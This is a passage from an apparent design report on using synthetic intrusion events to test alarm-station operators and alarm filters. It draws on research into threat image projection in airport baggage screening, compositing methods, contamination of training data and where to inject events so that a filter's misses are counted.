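The one statistically significant effect of the insertions was harmful. The three general operators who saw the related photographs averaged 13.1 false alarms per half-hour, compared with 6.1 for the four who saw no objects and 4.4 for the six who saw shapes. With groups this small, one excitable person among the three could have caused much of the difference. Donald also made many such comparisons, so one could easily have come out significant by chance.

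The result still deserves attention because these operators' work was the most similar to that of an alarm station. Donald suggests that the photographs may have given people too narrow an idea of what to look for. Someone who has just seen a picture of a theft may start to mistake ordinary movements for thefts.

The 13 general operators were also unusually careful, because Donald had excluded 26 operators from the analysis, mostly for raising so many false alarms on the skills test or the video that they seemed to be guessing. Seventeen of the 26 were general operators, so the results left out more than half of the general operators who took part. A real alarm station would have to include such operators when working out how often injections sent guards to the fence unnecessarily.

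In interviews afterwards, many participants said they thought the objects had helped. One said that when a shape popped up, "my attention would suddenly increase." The shapes often irritated specialists, and one objected, "We watch for people, not shapes." Operators preferred the photographs because they showed the body language that went with a theft, but one participant pointed out that this behaviour was obvious in the photographs and subtle in the video. Two general operators mistakenly thought the shapes marked where the next target would appear.

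People who felt more alert did not find more targets. A site that tried injection would therefore learn little about its effect on detection by asking operators whether it helped, but their comments could reveal misunderstandings like the one about the shapes.

### Differences from baggage screening

Donald attributes the disappointing result largely to the differences between CCTV and X-ray images. A bag stays still while a screener searches it, but people in a video keep moving. Even an alert participant missed the target if they were watching the wrong person for two seconds. Some specialists coped by noticing suspicious behaviour before the theft and following the person responsible, a skill that a still photograph of the theft could not teach.

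Deciding what to insert is also harder. An X-ray screener looks for objects, so a picture of a gun is an obvious choice, but a CCTV operator looks for behaviour, and the same hand movement may be theft or ordinary work. Lighting, camera angle and distance vary much more in video than in X-ray images, which makes a realistic insertion harder to produce.

The objects also stood out because they appeared suddenly in the middle of a continuous scene, sometimes where no person would have been, whereas TIP software can show a fictional weapon from the moment the bag appears. Donald made them conspicuous on purpose, to keep people alert without distracting them for long. The experiment also left out feedback, to isolate the effect of the pictures. Even Wilkinson's dissimilar signals, which did improve detection, came with full feedback.

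The most important difference from TIP may be that Donald's participants always knew which targets were artificial. TIP can keep screeners expecting real guns only because the fictional guns look the same. Donald's participants had a separate word for the inserted objects and could come to expect more shapes or photographs without expecting more thefts. Donald acknowledges that this might limit the effect on expectations.

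Participants also saw 12 real targets an hour, far more than operators would see at work, so they had little need of artificial ones to remind them that something might happen. The experiment therefore did not test injection for its intended use, when real targets are rare.

### When an alarm chooses the camera

Perimeter alarm assessment shares only some of these difficulties. *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017), from the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, distinguishes between operators who watch the cameras continuously and systems that call up a picture when an alarm goes off. For alarm-triggered systems, it recommends automatically showing five seconds of video from before the alarm and ten from after it, with the live view on another monitor.

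That gives the operator a clip of about 15 seconds from a known place. In some ways, the clip is more like an X-rayed bag than Donald's 90-minute video. The last column below combines this arrangement with a possible design for synthetic events.

| | Baggage screening | Donald's video | Perimeter alarm assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | A still image of one bag | Continuous video of a workplace | A short clip from one camera, plus the live view |
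| Chance of a second look | Yes | No | Yes, by replaying the clip |
| Usual target | A forbidden object | A movement of two seconds at most | A person where nobody should be |
| How an insertion appears | As part of the bag's image | Abruptly, in the middle of a scene | As part of the clip from its first frame |
| Response to an insertion | The same as to a real threat | A different word | The same as to a real intruder |
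| Feedback | Yes | None | Possible after every event |

With the alarm, operators know where to look, and with the replay, they can still catch a target after a moment's inattention. The target should also be easier to see. CPNI advises that an intruder must fill at least a tenth of the screen's height for an operator to detect them, and Donald notes that general operators usually deal with larger movements than those in the diamond video. Detection rates in CCTV experiments depend greatly on how visible the target is. In one experiment that Donald cites, people detected 85 percent of targets when the target was someone carrying an open umbrella in a scene with no other umbrellas. Participants in Andrew and colleagues' diamond experiment detected only 25 percent.

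Donald's null result is therefore good evidence against putting conspicuous pictures on surveillance screens, but weak evidence against adding a realistic intruder to an alarm clip. Injection might still help little when clips are clear. If operators already recognise 98 percent of intruders, for example, it can add at most two percentage points.

Two of the difficulties with CCTV remain. Rain, darkness and shadows change how a real intruder looks, so the software would have to reproduce their effects on a synthetic one. Where maintenance staff or patrols may legitimately walk near a fence, the operator also has to judge from a person's behaviour whether they belong there, and the video alone may not be enough to tell.

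Many alarm operators also do some open surveillance. CPNI recommends that someone regularly view the perimeter cameras, even where screens normally stay blank until an alarm, because the sensors may miss something. Donald's experiment is much more relevant to this part of the job. Practice at judging alarm clips would not necessarily help an operator notice an intruder who had set off no alarm, so a site that wanted to improve open surveillance would need to test that separately.

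### Recent work in control rooms

Some newer research tries to direct operators' attention without inserting any targets. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, tested a headset called Scantracker in the operations centre of Quebec City's airport, where staff watch a wall of 60 cameras. The headset tracks eye movements and gives a warning when the wearer neglects a camera, looks at one for too long or seems to be losing concentration.

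Ten operators took part, four with the headset and six without. For security reasons, the researchers could not intervene during live surveillance, so they collected operators' opinions and workload ratings and did not try to measure the full effect on detection. In an earlier simulation described by Marois and colleagues, Scantracker reduced the time people spent on visual search but did not help them detect more incidents. Like Donald's experiment, this suggests that getting people to look at the screen is not enough to make them recognise what is happening on it.

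*Smooth Operator* describes a virtual reality control room, another way to avoid the difficulty of testing in a working one. Researchers can use it to study how support systems affect operators under controlled conditions. A nuclear site would probably be at least as reluctant as an airport to allow experiments on live surveillance, so a first trial of synthetic intrusions would most likely use recorded alarms on a copy of the console. Operators would then know they were being tested, which is the problem Neil and colleagues had set out to avoid.

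## Building synthetic events that neither people nor a filter can recognise

The shapes and photographs in Donald's experiment stood out so much that people could find them without searching. An injected event is more useful if operators can't tell it from a real one until the message appears. If a site also wants to test its alarm filter, the filter must not be able to tell the difference either. Airports have worked since the 1990s on synthetic events that look real to operators, which is easier to do with X-ray images than with video.

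### Merging an item into an X-ray image

An X-ray machine sends a beam through a bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. As Akcay and Breckon (2020) explain in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, denser materials weaken the beam more. A beam of intensity I₀ that crosses a thickness x of some material comes out with intensity

I = I₀ e<sup>−μx</sup>

where μ is how strongly the material weakens X-rays. This is the Beer–Lambert law. When a beam crosses two objects, the exponents add, so the fractions that get through multiply. If a pile of clothes lets through 50 percent of the beam and part of a gun lets through 20 percent, the two together let through 10 percent. Software can therefore insert a gun by multiplying the picture of the bag by the picture of the gun, pixel by pixel.

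*Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers reverse this arithmetic to extract an object from a real scan, dividing each pixel by an estimate of the background. In the example, dividing 10 percent by 50 percent gives the gun's own 20 percent.

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019) took a weighted average of two colour images instead of multiplying, with 90 percent of the weight on the weapon. With the values above, a weighted average would give 23 percent, so the gun would look slightly more transparent in a pile of clothes than on its own. A screener would probably not notice, but the error would recur in every image made this way, and a model could learn it.

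Multiplication has its own errors. It ignores scatter, the X-rays that bounce off one object and hit the detector in the wrong place. The beam also spreads out like a fan, so an object looks taller the closer it is to the source. Rogers and colleagues give a formula for scaling an inserted object to its depth:

α = 1 + d (l₁/l₀ − 1)

Here d runs from 0 at the source side to 1 at the far side, and l₀ and l₁ are the object's heights in the image at those two positions. An object that is 60 pixels tall at the source side and 40 at the far side should be 50 pixels tall halfway between. The object's noise also has to match the scan's, because a clean picture of a gun pasted into a noisy scan will look too smooth.

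Software can turn a flat picture of a gun like the hand of a clock, but it can't show the gun from another side, so a library needs several scans of each object. Rogers and colleagues suggest calculating the missing views from computer-aided design models. This would also let an airport add a new kind of weapon, such as a 3D-printed one, without obtaining it.

The software must then choose where to place the weapon. Bhowmik and colleagues separated the bag from the empty background by brightness, filled any holes in its outline and tried random positions until the whole weapon fell inside the bag. The weapon could still appear to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe.

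### Three-dimensional scans

Many airports now use computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-ray measurements from many directions into a three-dimensional image. Screeners can rotate this image, so a synthetic item that passes through a shoe is much easier to spot. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, 2020) describes a four-step method for avoiding such errors.

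The first step is to isolate the threat. Someone scans it alone, on light foam if it needs support, and software removes the background. The software gives less weight to doubtful points around the edge, so the item blends in without a hard outline.

The second step maps the bag by giving each voxel, a small cube of the image, a penalty. The penalty is zero for empty space inside the bag, rises with density for the contents, and is highest for space outside the bag.

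The third step looks for the position and angle with the lowest total cost:

cost = D + 0.01 N + h

D is the summed cost of all the voxels that the item would occupy, N is the number of those voxels above a set density, and h is the item's height in the bag. The second term discourages positions where most of the item lies in empty space but one end cuts through something solid. The third term pulls the item downwards so that it doesn't float. Few bags have enough empty space for a large weapon, so the software may also place one among low-density contents, usually clothes. It searches the possible positions and angles by starting from many random guesses and repeatedly moving each one towards the best solutions found so far. It then adds the item's voxel values to the bag's instead of multiplying them, because a CT voxel value measures how strongly the material at that point weakens the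 beam, and those values add up in the exponent of the Beer–Lambert law.

The last step adds the dark and bright streaks that metal produces across a CT image. A gun would look false without streaks, or if its streaks were unaffected by the other metal in the bag. The software works out which X-ray paths would have crossed metal, distorts the measurements along them and reconstructs the image from the altered data.

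Wang and colleagues rated 100 randomly chosen results: 92 as good, six as medium and two as bad. A medium result had a flaw that took more than two minutes of careful inspection to find. The developers were rating their own work, and screeners who look at such images all day might be stricter.

Wang and colleagues also converted the cost into an automatic quality score from 0 to 100, so that a system could reject poor images before anyone saw them. In a separate set of 150 images, the good ones averaged 83 and the bad ones 46. However, scores varied so widely within each group that a cut-off high enough to exclude the bad images would also reject many good ones. An automatic score for synthetic intrusions would probably have the same weakness, so a person should review each event before it goes into the library.

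### How realistic screeners find the images

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger first interviewed nine screeners. Five had noticed items in impossible positions or at odd angles. Four said that an image could be technically perfect and still show an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. None had noticed a sound or delay that revealed an insertion.

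Fifty-one other screeners then rated 600 TIP images from 14 conventional X-ray machines at one European airport. At least 12 people rated each image on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share of images with an average rating on the unrealistic side. These shares are corrected because the sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed at work.

| Problem | All images | Item in a bag | Item among loose things in a tray |
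|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely position | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Unnatural angle | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these artefacts | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unlikely scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of the above | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Almost all the problems came from trays. A tray holding only a belt and a wallet has nowhere to hide a bomb, but in a full suitcase it is often impossible to tell which object lies above another, so a badly placed item looks plausible. No image's average rating indicated a problem with colour, size, resolution, distortion or edges. When first asked for a general impression, the screeners called only 14 percent of images artificial, but they found more faults when asked about specific ones. A screener at work is probably closer to the first situation.

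*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same three researchers, measures how much these flaws help screeners. It uses the same 600 images and ratings as the earlier paper, but gives the artefact rate as about one image in six rather than a third because it counts each artefact separately (17 percent for position and 15 percent for angle). About a quarter of the images had at least one of the two, and the figure reaches a third only when unlikely scenarios are also counted.

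In the later study, 83 screeners inspected the images in a simulated shift where a quarter of the bags contained a threat. The researchers analysed the results with a path model, a set of linked equations with an assumed order of cause and effect. In this model, the type of item and bag affects how much the item overlaps with other things and whether artefacts appear, and all of these affect how often screeners miss the threat.

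Items at unnatural angles were easier to find, but items in unlikely positions were not. This may be because people can notice a tilted object before they recognise it, but have to recognise two objects before they can see that one passes through the other. In the model, an unnatural angle lowered the miss rate by 6.5 percentage points. Since such angles occurred in about one image in six, removing them would raise the airport's miss rate by only about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The view of the item and the amount of overlap mattered considerably more.

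This is reassuring, but the path model relies on correlations among existing images, so its estimates depend on the assumed order of causes being correct. Screeners could also rate only the flaws they consciously noticed, and Riz à Porta and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that other flaws might affect detection.

The choice of bag distorted the scores far more than the artefacts did. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out bags with few contents, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Terrorists would presumably prefer a full bag, so TIP scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. The researchers recommend inserting more threat items into bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6 percent of images had artefacts, but still inserting some into trays so that screeners keep checking them.

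An alarm station could make the same mistake by using a flawless picture of an intruder standing upright in the middle of an empty, well-lit zone. Nearly every operator would recognise the intruder, so the station would learn little about how well they detect less obvious ones.

### Library rules and familiar images

European Union law regulates the contents of TIP libraries. Where TIP replaces other training, the 6,000 images that the European Commission requires must show both complete threats and their component parts, with each article in a variety of orientations. For TIP in general, the positions of threats must be spread evenly across the image area. Each system needs an administrator, and national authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic, relevant and up to date.

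The published rules set no yearly quota for new images. The minimum sometimes quoted, 100 replacements a year in a library of at least 1,000 images and 250 threat objects, comes from a 2017 circular for Britain's overseas territories, which Wang and colleagues cite. At that rate, replacing a library of 1,000 images would take ten years.

Some countries approve libraries centrally. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists a set of images approved for the country's aviation screening equipment. In France, the civil aviation technical service publishes a list of TIP certificates. In the December 2022 list (STAC, 2022), the library codes for one manufacturer's machines end in U22 and appear beside the date 31 December 2023. In the January 2026 list (STAC, 2026), they end in U25 and appear beside 31 December 2026. The libraries appear to be renewed regularly,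 perhaps every year.

The TIP library needs renewing because people remember pictures. In the study by Buser and colleagues, each screener saw an average of roughly 410 TIP events a year, drawn from a library of about 250 objects. An average screener would have seen each object once or twice a year, in a different bag each time. That is probably rare enough to limit memorising, although screeners may also tell each other about memorable items.

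Synthetic events would be easier to recognise at an alarm station than at an airport. If the station had a library of 50 synthetic intrusions and showed an operator one per shift, the operator would see each intrusion four times over a year of 200 shifts. A fence also looks much the same from week to week, unlike the constantly changing bags at an airport, so the operator might recognise a particular figure within a second.

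Suppose an operator recognises 70 percent of unfamiliar intrusions and every familiar one. If a third of the year's events are familiar, the operator will score 80 percent with no improvement in skill. Scores would rise as the library aged, and managers might conclude that the programme was working.

To detect this, the station could keep adding new events of similar difficulty and compare hit rates on first and later showings. A large airport could make the same comparison using its existing records. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, each threat item appeared an average of 376 times in a year across all staff, often enough to check whether groups of items became easier to detect the longer they were in use.

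### Four ways to create an intrusion

This part is all design reasoning. A site could send a real person to the fence, replay a recording of an earlier intrusion test, insert a recorded figure into current video, or create the scene with a video generator.

| Method | What is genuine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staged walk | The person, the sensor signal, the video and the weather | Takes staff and planning, so a site can hold only a few |
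| Replayed recording | Everything, but from another day | Light, weather and parked vehicles may not match the present |
| Composited figure | The background and the current weather | The shadow, the lighting on the figure and the sensor signal have to be made to match |
| Generated video | Possibly nothing | Details of the site may be wrong, and the sensor signal has to be invented |

A site should judge the other three methods against staged walks. One evening of walks in different clothes, postures and zones could also supply those methods with recordings and cut-out figures for months.

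Replay is the simplest of the other methods, and it works equally well for harmless alarms, which a station needs in order to measure false alarms. But the recording has to match current conditions. If it rained an hour ago and the ground in the clip is dry, an attentive operator will notice.

Compositing solves the background problem by using the current picture, but the physics differs from that of X-rays. A person blocks the light from whatever is behind them, so the figure has to replace the background. Multiplication is useful mainly for the shadow, which darkens the ground by a fraction. The software also has to hide any part of the figure that is behind something else, such as the wires of a fence or the long grass around someone's feet. Size depends on distance, so a figure 120 pixels tall at 50 metres should be about 60 pixels tall at 100.

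Generated video offers the most variety, because a designer can ask for behaviour that staff could not safely act out. Current generators can produce convincing footage of a person at a fence, but the operator knows the real fence and may notice a missing post. It is safer to generate only the figure and composite it into real footage. A nuclear site would need to run the generator on its own computers, since few sites would want to send pictures of their perimeter to an outside company.

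### Making the evidence agree

A screener judges one picture, but an alarm operator compares several kinds of evidence. In a synthetic event, the behaviour in the video therefore has to match the sensor that raised the alarm. If a fence sensor reports vibration, the figure should touch the fence at that moment, not three seconds later. The clock in the corner of the picture has to be right, and the lighting has to match the time of day.

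Nearby cameras can also expose a synthetic intruder. An operator who sees someone walk out of one view will often switch to the next, and if the intruder never arrives there, the event is obviously false. The live view beside the recorded clip can also give it away. A designer could avoid this by having the figure leave the frame before the clip ends, but if synthetic intruders always left and staged ones often stayed, operators would learn the difference. Snow is a problem for every method except a staged walk, because a real person leaves tracks.

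The simplest solution is to use each event only in conditions it suits. The library would record the zone, time of day, season, weather and sensor type for every event, and the software would choose only from those that matched current conditions. But of 200 events, perhaps ten would suit a wet winter night in a given zone, and operators would learn to recognise them. A site should therefore build its library around the conditions in which it plans to inject most often.

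Before using the events on shift, the site could show operators a mixture of staged and synthetic clips and ask them to identify the synthetic ones. Over 200 judgements, a success rate above about 57 percent would be unlikely to be due to chance. The site should also ask what gave the synthetic clips away, including cues outside the picture, such as a slight delay or a tendency to arrive on the hour.

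### What a filter may react to

Even if operators did no better than chance on such a test, the filter might still tell synthetic clips from real ones. A composited figure may have noise from one camera while the background has noise from another. Its edges may be slightly too soft, or the software may have compressed its pixels twice and the rest of the picture once. People ignore such differences, but a machine-learning model uses whatever patterns helped it during training, even if they have nothing to do with intruders.

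Editing traces can make even a convincing picture an unfair test of the filter, by raising or lowering the score the filter gives it. A model that has learned to associate these traces with intrusions will pass synthetic events that it would have suppressed if they were real, while a model that was not trained on such traces may give the event an unusually low score and suppress an intruder that it would normally have caught.

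The danger is greatest when every threat in a test is artificial and every harmless example is genuine. Akcay and Breckon describe a set of freight-container images from University College London whose test set contains 5,000 harmless scans and 5,000 scans with threats inserted by software. A detector could in principle do well on this test by recognising signs of insertion, so a high score alone would not show that it had learned to recognise threats.

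The experiment by Bhowmik and colleagues is an early example of a fairer comparison. They collected 7,603 real X-ray images of bags containing firearms, firearm parts or knives, and made an equal number of composites from 3,366 harmless bags and 123 separate items. They trained detectors on real images, on composites, or on an even mix of the two, keeping the total number of images the same. The table gives their best detector's mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the items and makes fewer false reports.

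| Training images | Tested on real images | Tested on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Composites | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half of each | 0.81 | 0.89 |

In tests on composites alone, the first two detectors would have seemed equally good, although one was clearly worse at finding real weapons. Some differences were also larger than the average shows. Another detector, trained on real images, scored 0.73 on real knives and 0.85 on composited ones.

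Bhowmik and colleagues attribute the weaker results to differences between the two sets of images, especially the small number of weapons in the composites. The detector trained on composites missed knives that looked unlike any in its training images. The researchers did not test whether it had also learned traces of the editing, so the two explanations can't be separated. The detectors date from 2019, and a modern filter may behave differently, but it could also be better at finding those traces.

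### Comparing the filter's scores on real and synthetic intrusions

A site can separate the explanations by making synthetic copies of staged intrusions. Someone walks up to the fence while the cameras and sensors record. The designers then take footage of the empty zone from a few minutes earlier and insert a figure with similar clothes, size, path and timing. The filter scores both versions on a separate computer. Because the place, weather and behaviour are nearly identical, a consistent difference in the scores must come mostly from how the designers made the copy.

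Suppose a site stages 60 walks, and the filter passes 54 of the real recordings and 59 of the copies. Tests with the copies would suggest that the filter misses fewer than 2 percent of intrusions, although it missed 10 percent of the real recordings. But 60 pairs are too few to be sure that the filter passes copies more often than originals. If it passed only the copy in six pairs and only the original in one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

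The filter's underlying scores can show a difference more clearly than the count of passed and suppressed alarms. Most filters score each alarm, for example between 0 and 1, and suppress those below a threshold. If the copies score 0.06 higher on average, and the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error with 60 pairs is about 0.04 either way. The site could then be fairly confident that the filter treats copies differently, even though the count was inconclusive.

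Two further comparisons would help find the cause. The designers could cut a real person out of a staged recording and paste them back in the same place, so that only the editing changed. They could also insert a fox or a plastic bag into an empty scene, using the same method as for the figures. If the filter scores an inserted fox higher than a real one, it is probably reacting to the insertion.

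The site should compare results separately for day, night, rain and different cameras, because opposite differences by day and night could cancel each other out. It also has to repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the filter, replaces a camera or changes the editing software. The results apply only to behaviour that staff can stage. If the copies fail the comparison, the site can still use them to keep operators alert, but it should measure the filter with staged walks.

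### Keeping injected events out of the training data

Developers periodically retrain many filters on the station's own records, in which operators label each alarm as an intrusion or a nuisance. Injected events can spoil this training in two ways, depending on how they appear in the log.

If the log records synthetic events as intrusions, they will dominate that category. Two in each of three daily shifts make 2,190 a year, while the number of real intrusions is probably zero. A filter retrained on that log could learn to recognise the figures in the library, or the traces left by the software that inserted them. Its score on injected events would then climb towards 100 percent without any improvement on real intruders. Operators also come to recognise old images, but a model can memorise the whole library.

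The worse possibility is that an operator who has been told an event was synthetic may close the alarm as harmless, since nobody was at the fence. If the developers then train the filter on that label, they will be training it to classify a person climbing the fence as a nuisance alarm. More realistic synthetic intruders make the filter more likely to suppress real ones.

Every injected event needs a permanent record in a protected log that the filter cannot read while judging alarms. Before each retraining, the developers use that log to remove the events from the training data. They also have to remove other clips made from the same source recordings. If a figure from one staged walk appears in 20 synthetic events, training on one of them helps the filter recognise the other 19.

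Contamination is easier to overlook when it is less direct. Developers who try five versions of a filter and keep the one that scores best on injected events have fitted their choice to the library, even if no version was trained on it. The same happens when they adjust the suppression threshold until the injected events pass. A site should reserve some events for the final measurement and use them in none of these decisions.

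Developers can still train a filter on synthetic intrusions, and may need to when there are hardly any real ones. They should make these from different walkers and recordings than those in the test library, and preferably with different software, so that the test library remains new to the filter. Akcay and Breckon cite several studies in which composites improved detectors. In an experiment by Bhowmik and colleagues, a mixture of real images and composites did worse than real images alone, but the composites replaced half of the real images. A site that added composites to all its staged recordings might well do better.

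## Choosing where to inject so that the filter's misses are counted

Even a perfectly realistic synthetic intrusion doesn't test the filter if the software inserts it after the filter has run. The injection point therefore determines which misses a site can count. This matters more as filters improve, because the newest ones remove almost every alarm before an operator sees it.

### Filters for perimeter alarms

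Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues note in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* that nuisance and false alarms often overwhelm alarm station operators. Teams that defend computer networks have a similar problem and also use filters. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a large organisation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts came from real attacks. A filter that suppressed every alert there would be right about 99.99 percent of the time but miss every attack. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters at a fixed miss rate, so that a filter cannot score well by suppressing everything.

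The best-documented filter for nuclear sites is Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which the US government's Sandia National Laboratories developed with a small company, Management Sciences. According to *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025), radar, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, report whatever moves. DMA combines their reports into tracks and raises an alarm only when a track looks like deliberate movement towards the site. A site can then set its sensors to be very sensitive and rely on DMA to remove the resulting nuisance alarms.

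The filter has many nuisance alarms to remove. In one brief shower, a radar produced about 100 of them and one real alarm. On another rainy day, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) counted about 5,000 alarms from radar and video, but no nuisance alarms after DMA combined them.

An older Sandia system called ReKon shows how many real detections such a reduction may lose. ReKon used machine learning to combine five kinds of sensor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Smart Barrier Design and Evaluation* compares it with a conventional system on five months of data. Nuisance alarms fell from 8.86 a day to 0.02, or one every 50 days. Out of 133 true alarm events, ReKon detected one fewer than the conventional system. That is a good tradeoff if it holds up, but one loss in 133 is statistically consistent with losing up to about 3.5 percent of intrusions.

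DMA detected all 140 attempts in staged trials, 35 each by people walking, running and crawling in two different ways, as Russell (2026) reports in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*. Sandia has also run pilots at three US nuclear plants. It discussed its results with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in July 2024, and the NRC asked for a study of weaknesses that the trials might have missed. Russell expected the study to finish in June 2026 and a commercial version of DMA to be ready in September 2028. Sandia will probably classify any weaknesses it finds, so outsiders may never be able to judge the filter from published results.

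A good result at installation may also not last. CPNI warns that video software which learns what false alarms look like can learn to ignore regular behaviour that it should detect. It recommends regular checks on all systems, especially those with very few false alarms. A console may be silent because the filter works well or because it suppresses everything.

### Three places to inject

A site can send a person to the fence, feed a synthetic signal into the filter, or put a synthetic alarm directly on the operator's console.

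| Injection point | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Staged intrusion at the sensor | The sensor, the filter and the operator together | Behaviour that staff can't safely act out, and most combinations of zone, season and weather |
| Synthetic signal before the filter | The filter and the operator | Whether the sensor would have picked up a real intruder |
| Synthetic alarm at the console | The operator | The sensor and the filter |

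Training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, NNSA's *PPS Design* (2025), give the probability of detecting an intruder as the probability that the sensor raises an alarm times the probability that someone assesses it correctly. A filter adds a third factor:

P(detection) = P(sensor) × P(filter) × P(operator)

Each stage receives only the intrusions that the previous stage passed on, so the site's detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If the sensor picks up 95 percent of intruders, the filter passes 90 percent of those, and operators recognise 90 percent of what they see, the site detects 77 percent of intruders. A staged intrusion tests all three stages, a signal injected before the filter tests the filter and the operators, and an alarm injected at the console tests only the operators.

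The word "detection" can obscure these differences. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Topical Report for DMA* that the NRC uses it for what the Department of Energy calls sensing, while the Department's "detection" includes the operator's assessment. Sandia's 140 successes are results for the sensors and the filter, and they don't show whether a tired operator would have recognised the person on the screen.

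Staged intrusions are the most convincing test, but a failure can be hard to trace. If someone walks up to the fence and nobody responds, the fault may lie with the sensor, the filter or the operator, and the site needs records from the sensor and the filter to find out which. A DMA filter signals an alarm to the console through a simple on-off contact. A console connected only in that way receives no information about what DMA suppressed, so the filter itself has to keep that record.

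Synthetic signals are easier to repeat, but harder to make for a filter that combines several sensors. If the designers insert a figure into the thermal video but nothing into the radar data, the filter may suppress the event because the two don't match. The site would then record a filter miss, even though the filter might have passed a real intruder that both sensors detected. The designers have to supply a consistent track to every sensor channel, including those that would have detected nothing.

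They also have to find where the filtering begins. A workshop presentation from a US nuclear innovation programme, GAIN (2021), describes DMA as having two layers of nuisance alarm suppression, and the cameras may run their own video analysis software before DMA receives anything. If a site injects after a layer, it can't count that layer's misses, so it has to inject before the first software that can discard an intruder.

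### How filter misses disappear from the score

Suppose a site injects 200 synthetic intrusions before the filter. Half are easy to recognise and half are subtle, perhaps because the figure is distant or partly hidden. The filter passes 98 of the easy events and 60 of the subtle ones. Of the events that reach them, operators detect 97 percent of the easy ones and 70 percent of the subtle ones.

| | Easy | Subtle | All |
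|---|---|---|---|
| Events injected | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Events the filter passes | 98 | 60 | 158 |
| Events operators detect | 95 | 42 | 137 |
| Score on displayed events only | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| End-to-end detection rate | 95% | 42% | 69% |
| Score if operators saw every event | 97% | 70% | 84% |

If the software scores an event only when it appears on the console, the site reports a detection rate of 87 percent. That rate leaves out the 42 events that the filter suppressed. The end-to-end detection rate, which includes them, is 69 percent. Operators missed 21 events, half as many as the filter did, but a manager who saw only the first figure would think that operators were responsible for every miss and might order more training.

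The displayed-only score can rise when the system gets worse. Suppose an update makes the filter stricter, so that it passes only 20 of the subtle events. Operators now see mostly easy cases, so their score rises from 87 to 92 percent, while the end-to-end rate drops from 69 to 55 percent.

Operators who saw all 200 events would have detected 84 percent, which suggests that the filter lowers the site's detection rate by 15 percentage points. This assumes that operators would recognise the suppressed subtle events as often as the ones that got through. The loss is smaller if the filter tends to drop events that people would also miss. If operators detected only 40 percent of the 40 suppressed subtle events, their overall detection rate without the filter would be 78 percent instead of 84.

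The comparison also leaves out the reason for having a filter, which is that without one the operators would have had to find the same intruders among hundreds or thousands of nuisance alarms. If this extra work lowered their hit rate from 84 percent to below 69 percent, the site would detect more intruders with the filter, despite its misses. To decide whether to install one, a site would therefore have to measure the end-to-end rate with the filter on and with it off, under a realistic load of alarms.

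The result also depends on the mix of events, which the designers choose. With 180 easy events and 20 subtle ones, the same filter and operators would produce an end-to-end rate of 90 percent. Changing the mix can therefore raise the overall rate without improving security. The site should report easy and subtle events separately, and the 42 percent rate for subtle intrusions probably needs the most attention.

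### Bags that a machine checks first

Airports have a version of this problem when software examines bags before people do. European law forbids auto-clear software from clearing an image that contains a TIP threat, so an airport in the example above would measure 84 percent rather than 69 percent.

The airport could still calculate the end-to-end rate if someone else tested the software on the same kinds of threat. It would multiply the filter's pass rate by the operators' detection rate for each kind, 98 percent by 97 percent for the easy threats and 60 percent by 70 percent for the subtle ones, and average the products to get 69 percent. Multiplying the overall averages, a 79 percent pass rate and an 84 percent detection rate when operators see everything, would wrongly give 66 percent. That figure is too low because the filter removes more of the events that operators would have missed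 anyway.

Other machines mark suspicious items and leave the decision to the screener. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested such an aid with 30 certified screeners and 31 students, who looked for guns and knives. Half of each group could have the aid put a red frame around the whole bag or around the suspected item. The aid helped the students but not the screeners. Even so, the screeners followed its advice more often than the students did, whether or not it indicated a target, although both groups said they trusted it about equally.

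The aid was right 75 percent of the time, and its errors were false alarms and frames around the wrong object. It never missed a target, so screeners could always safely follow a "no target" message. The experiment therefore could not show how many threats screeners would overlook if they relied on an aid that sometimes missed them.

An airport that uses TIP with a machine that frames suspected threats has to decide which fictional threats to frame. If none are framed, screeners who rely on the frames will miss more threats, and their scores will partly reflect the missing frames. If all are framed, screeners will practise only on threats that the machine has already found. The airport would need to frame roughly the same share of fictional threats as the machine marks among real test items.

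The injection point also matters when a filter ranks alarms instead of suppressing them. A synthetic alarm inserted at the console needs a rank, and a poor choice could reveal that it is synthetic or make it too easy to spot. The filter ranks an event inserted before it as it would a real one. If it ranks the event so low that nobody opens it in time, the site should count a failure of the whole system, even though the filter suppressed nothing.

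### Two streams of events

If the site in the example injects only before the filter, 62 percent of the events that reach its operators are easy, rising to 83 percent after the stricter update. Operators would see fewer difficult cases and might come to expect intruders to be obvious. Injecting only at the console avoids this but does not test the filter.

The remedy is to run two separate streams. This is a proposed design, and no alarm station is known to have tried it.

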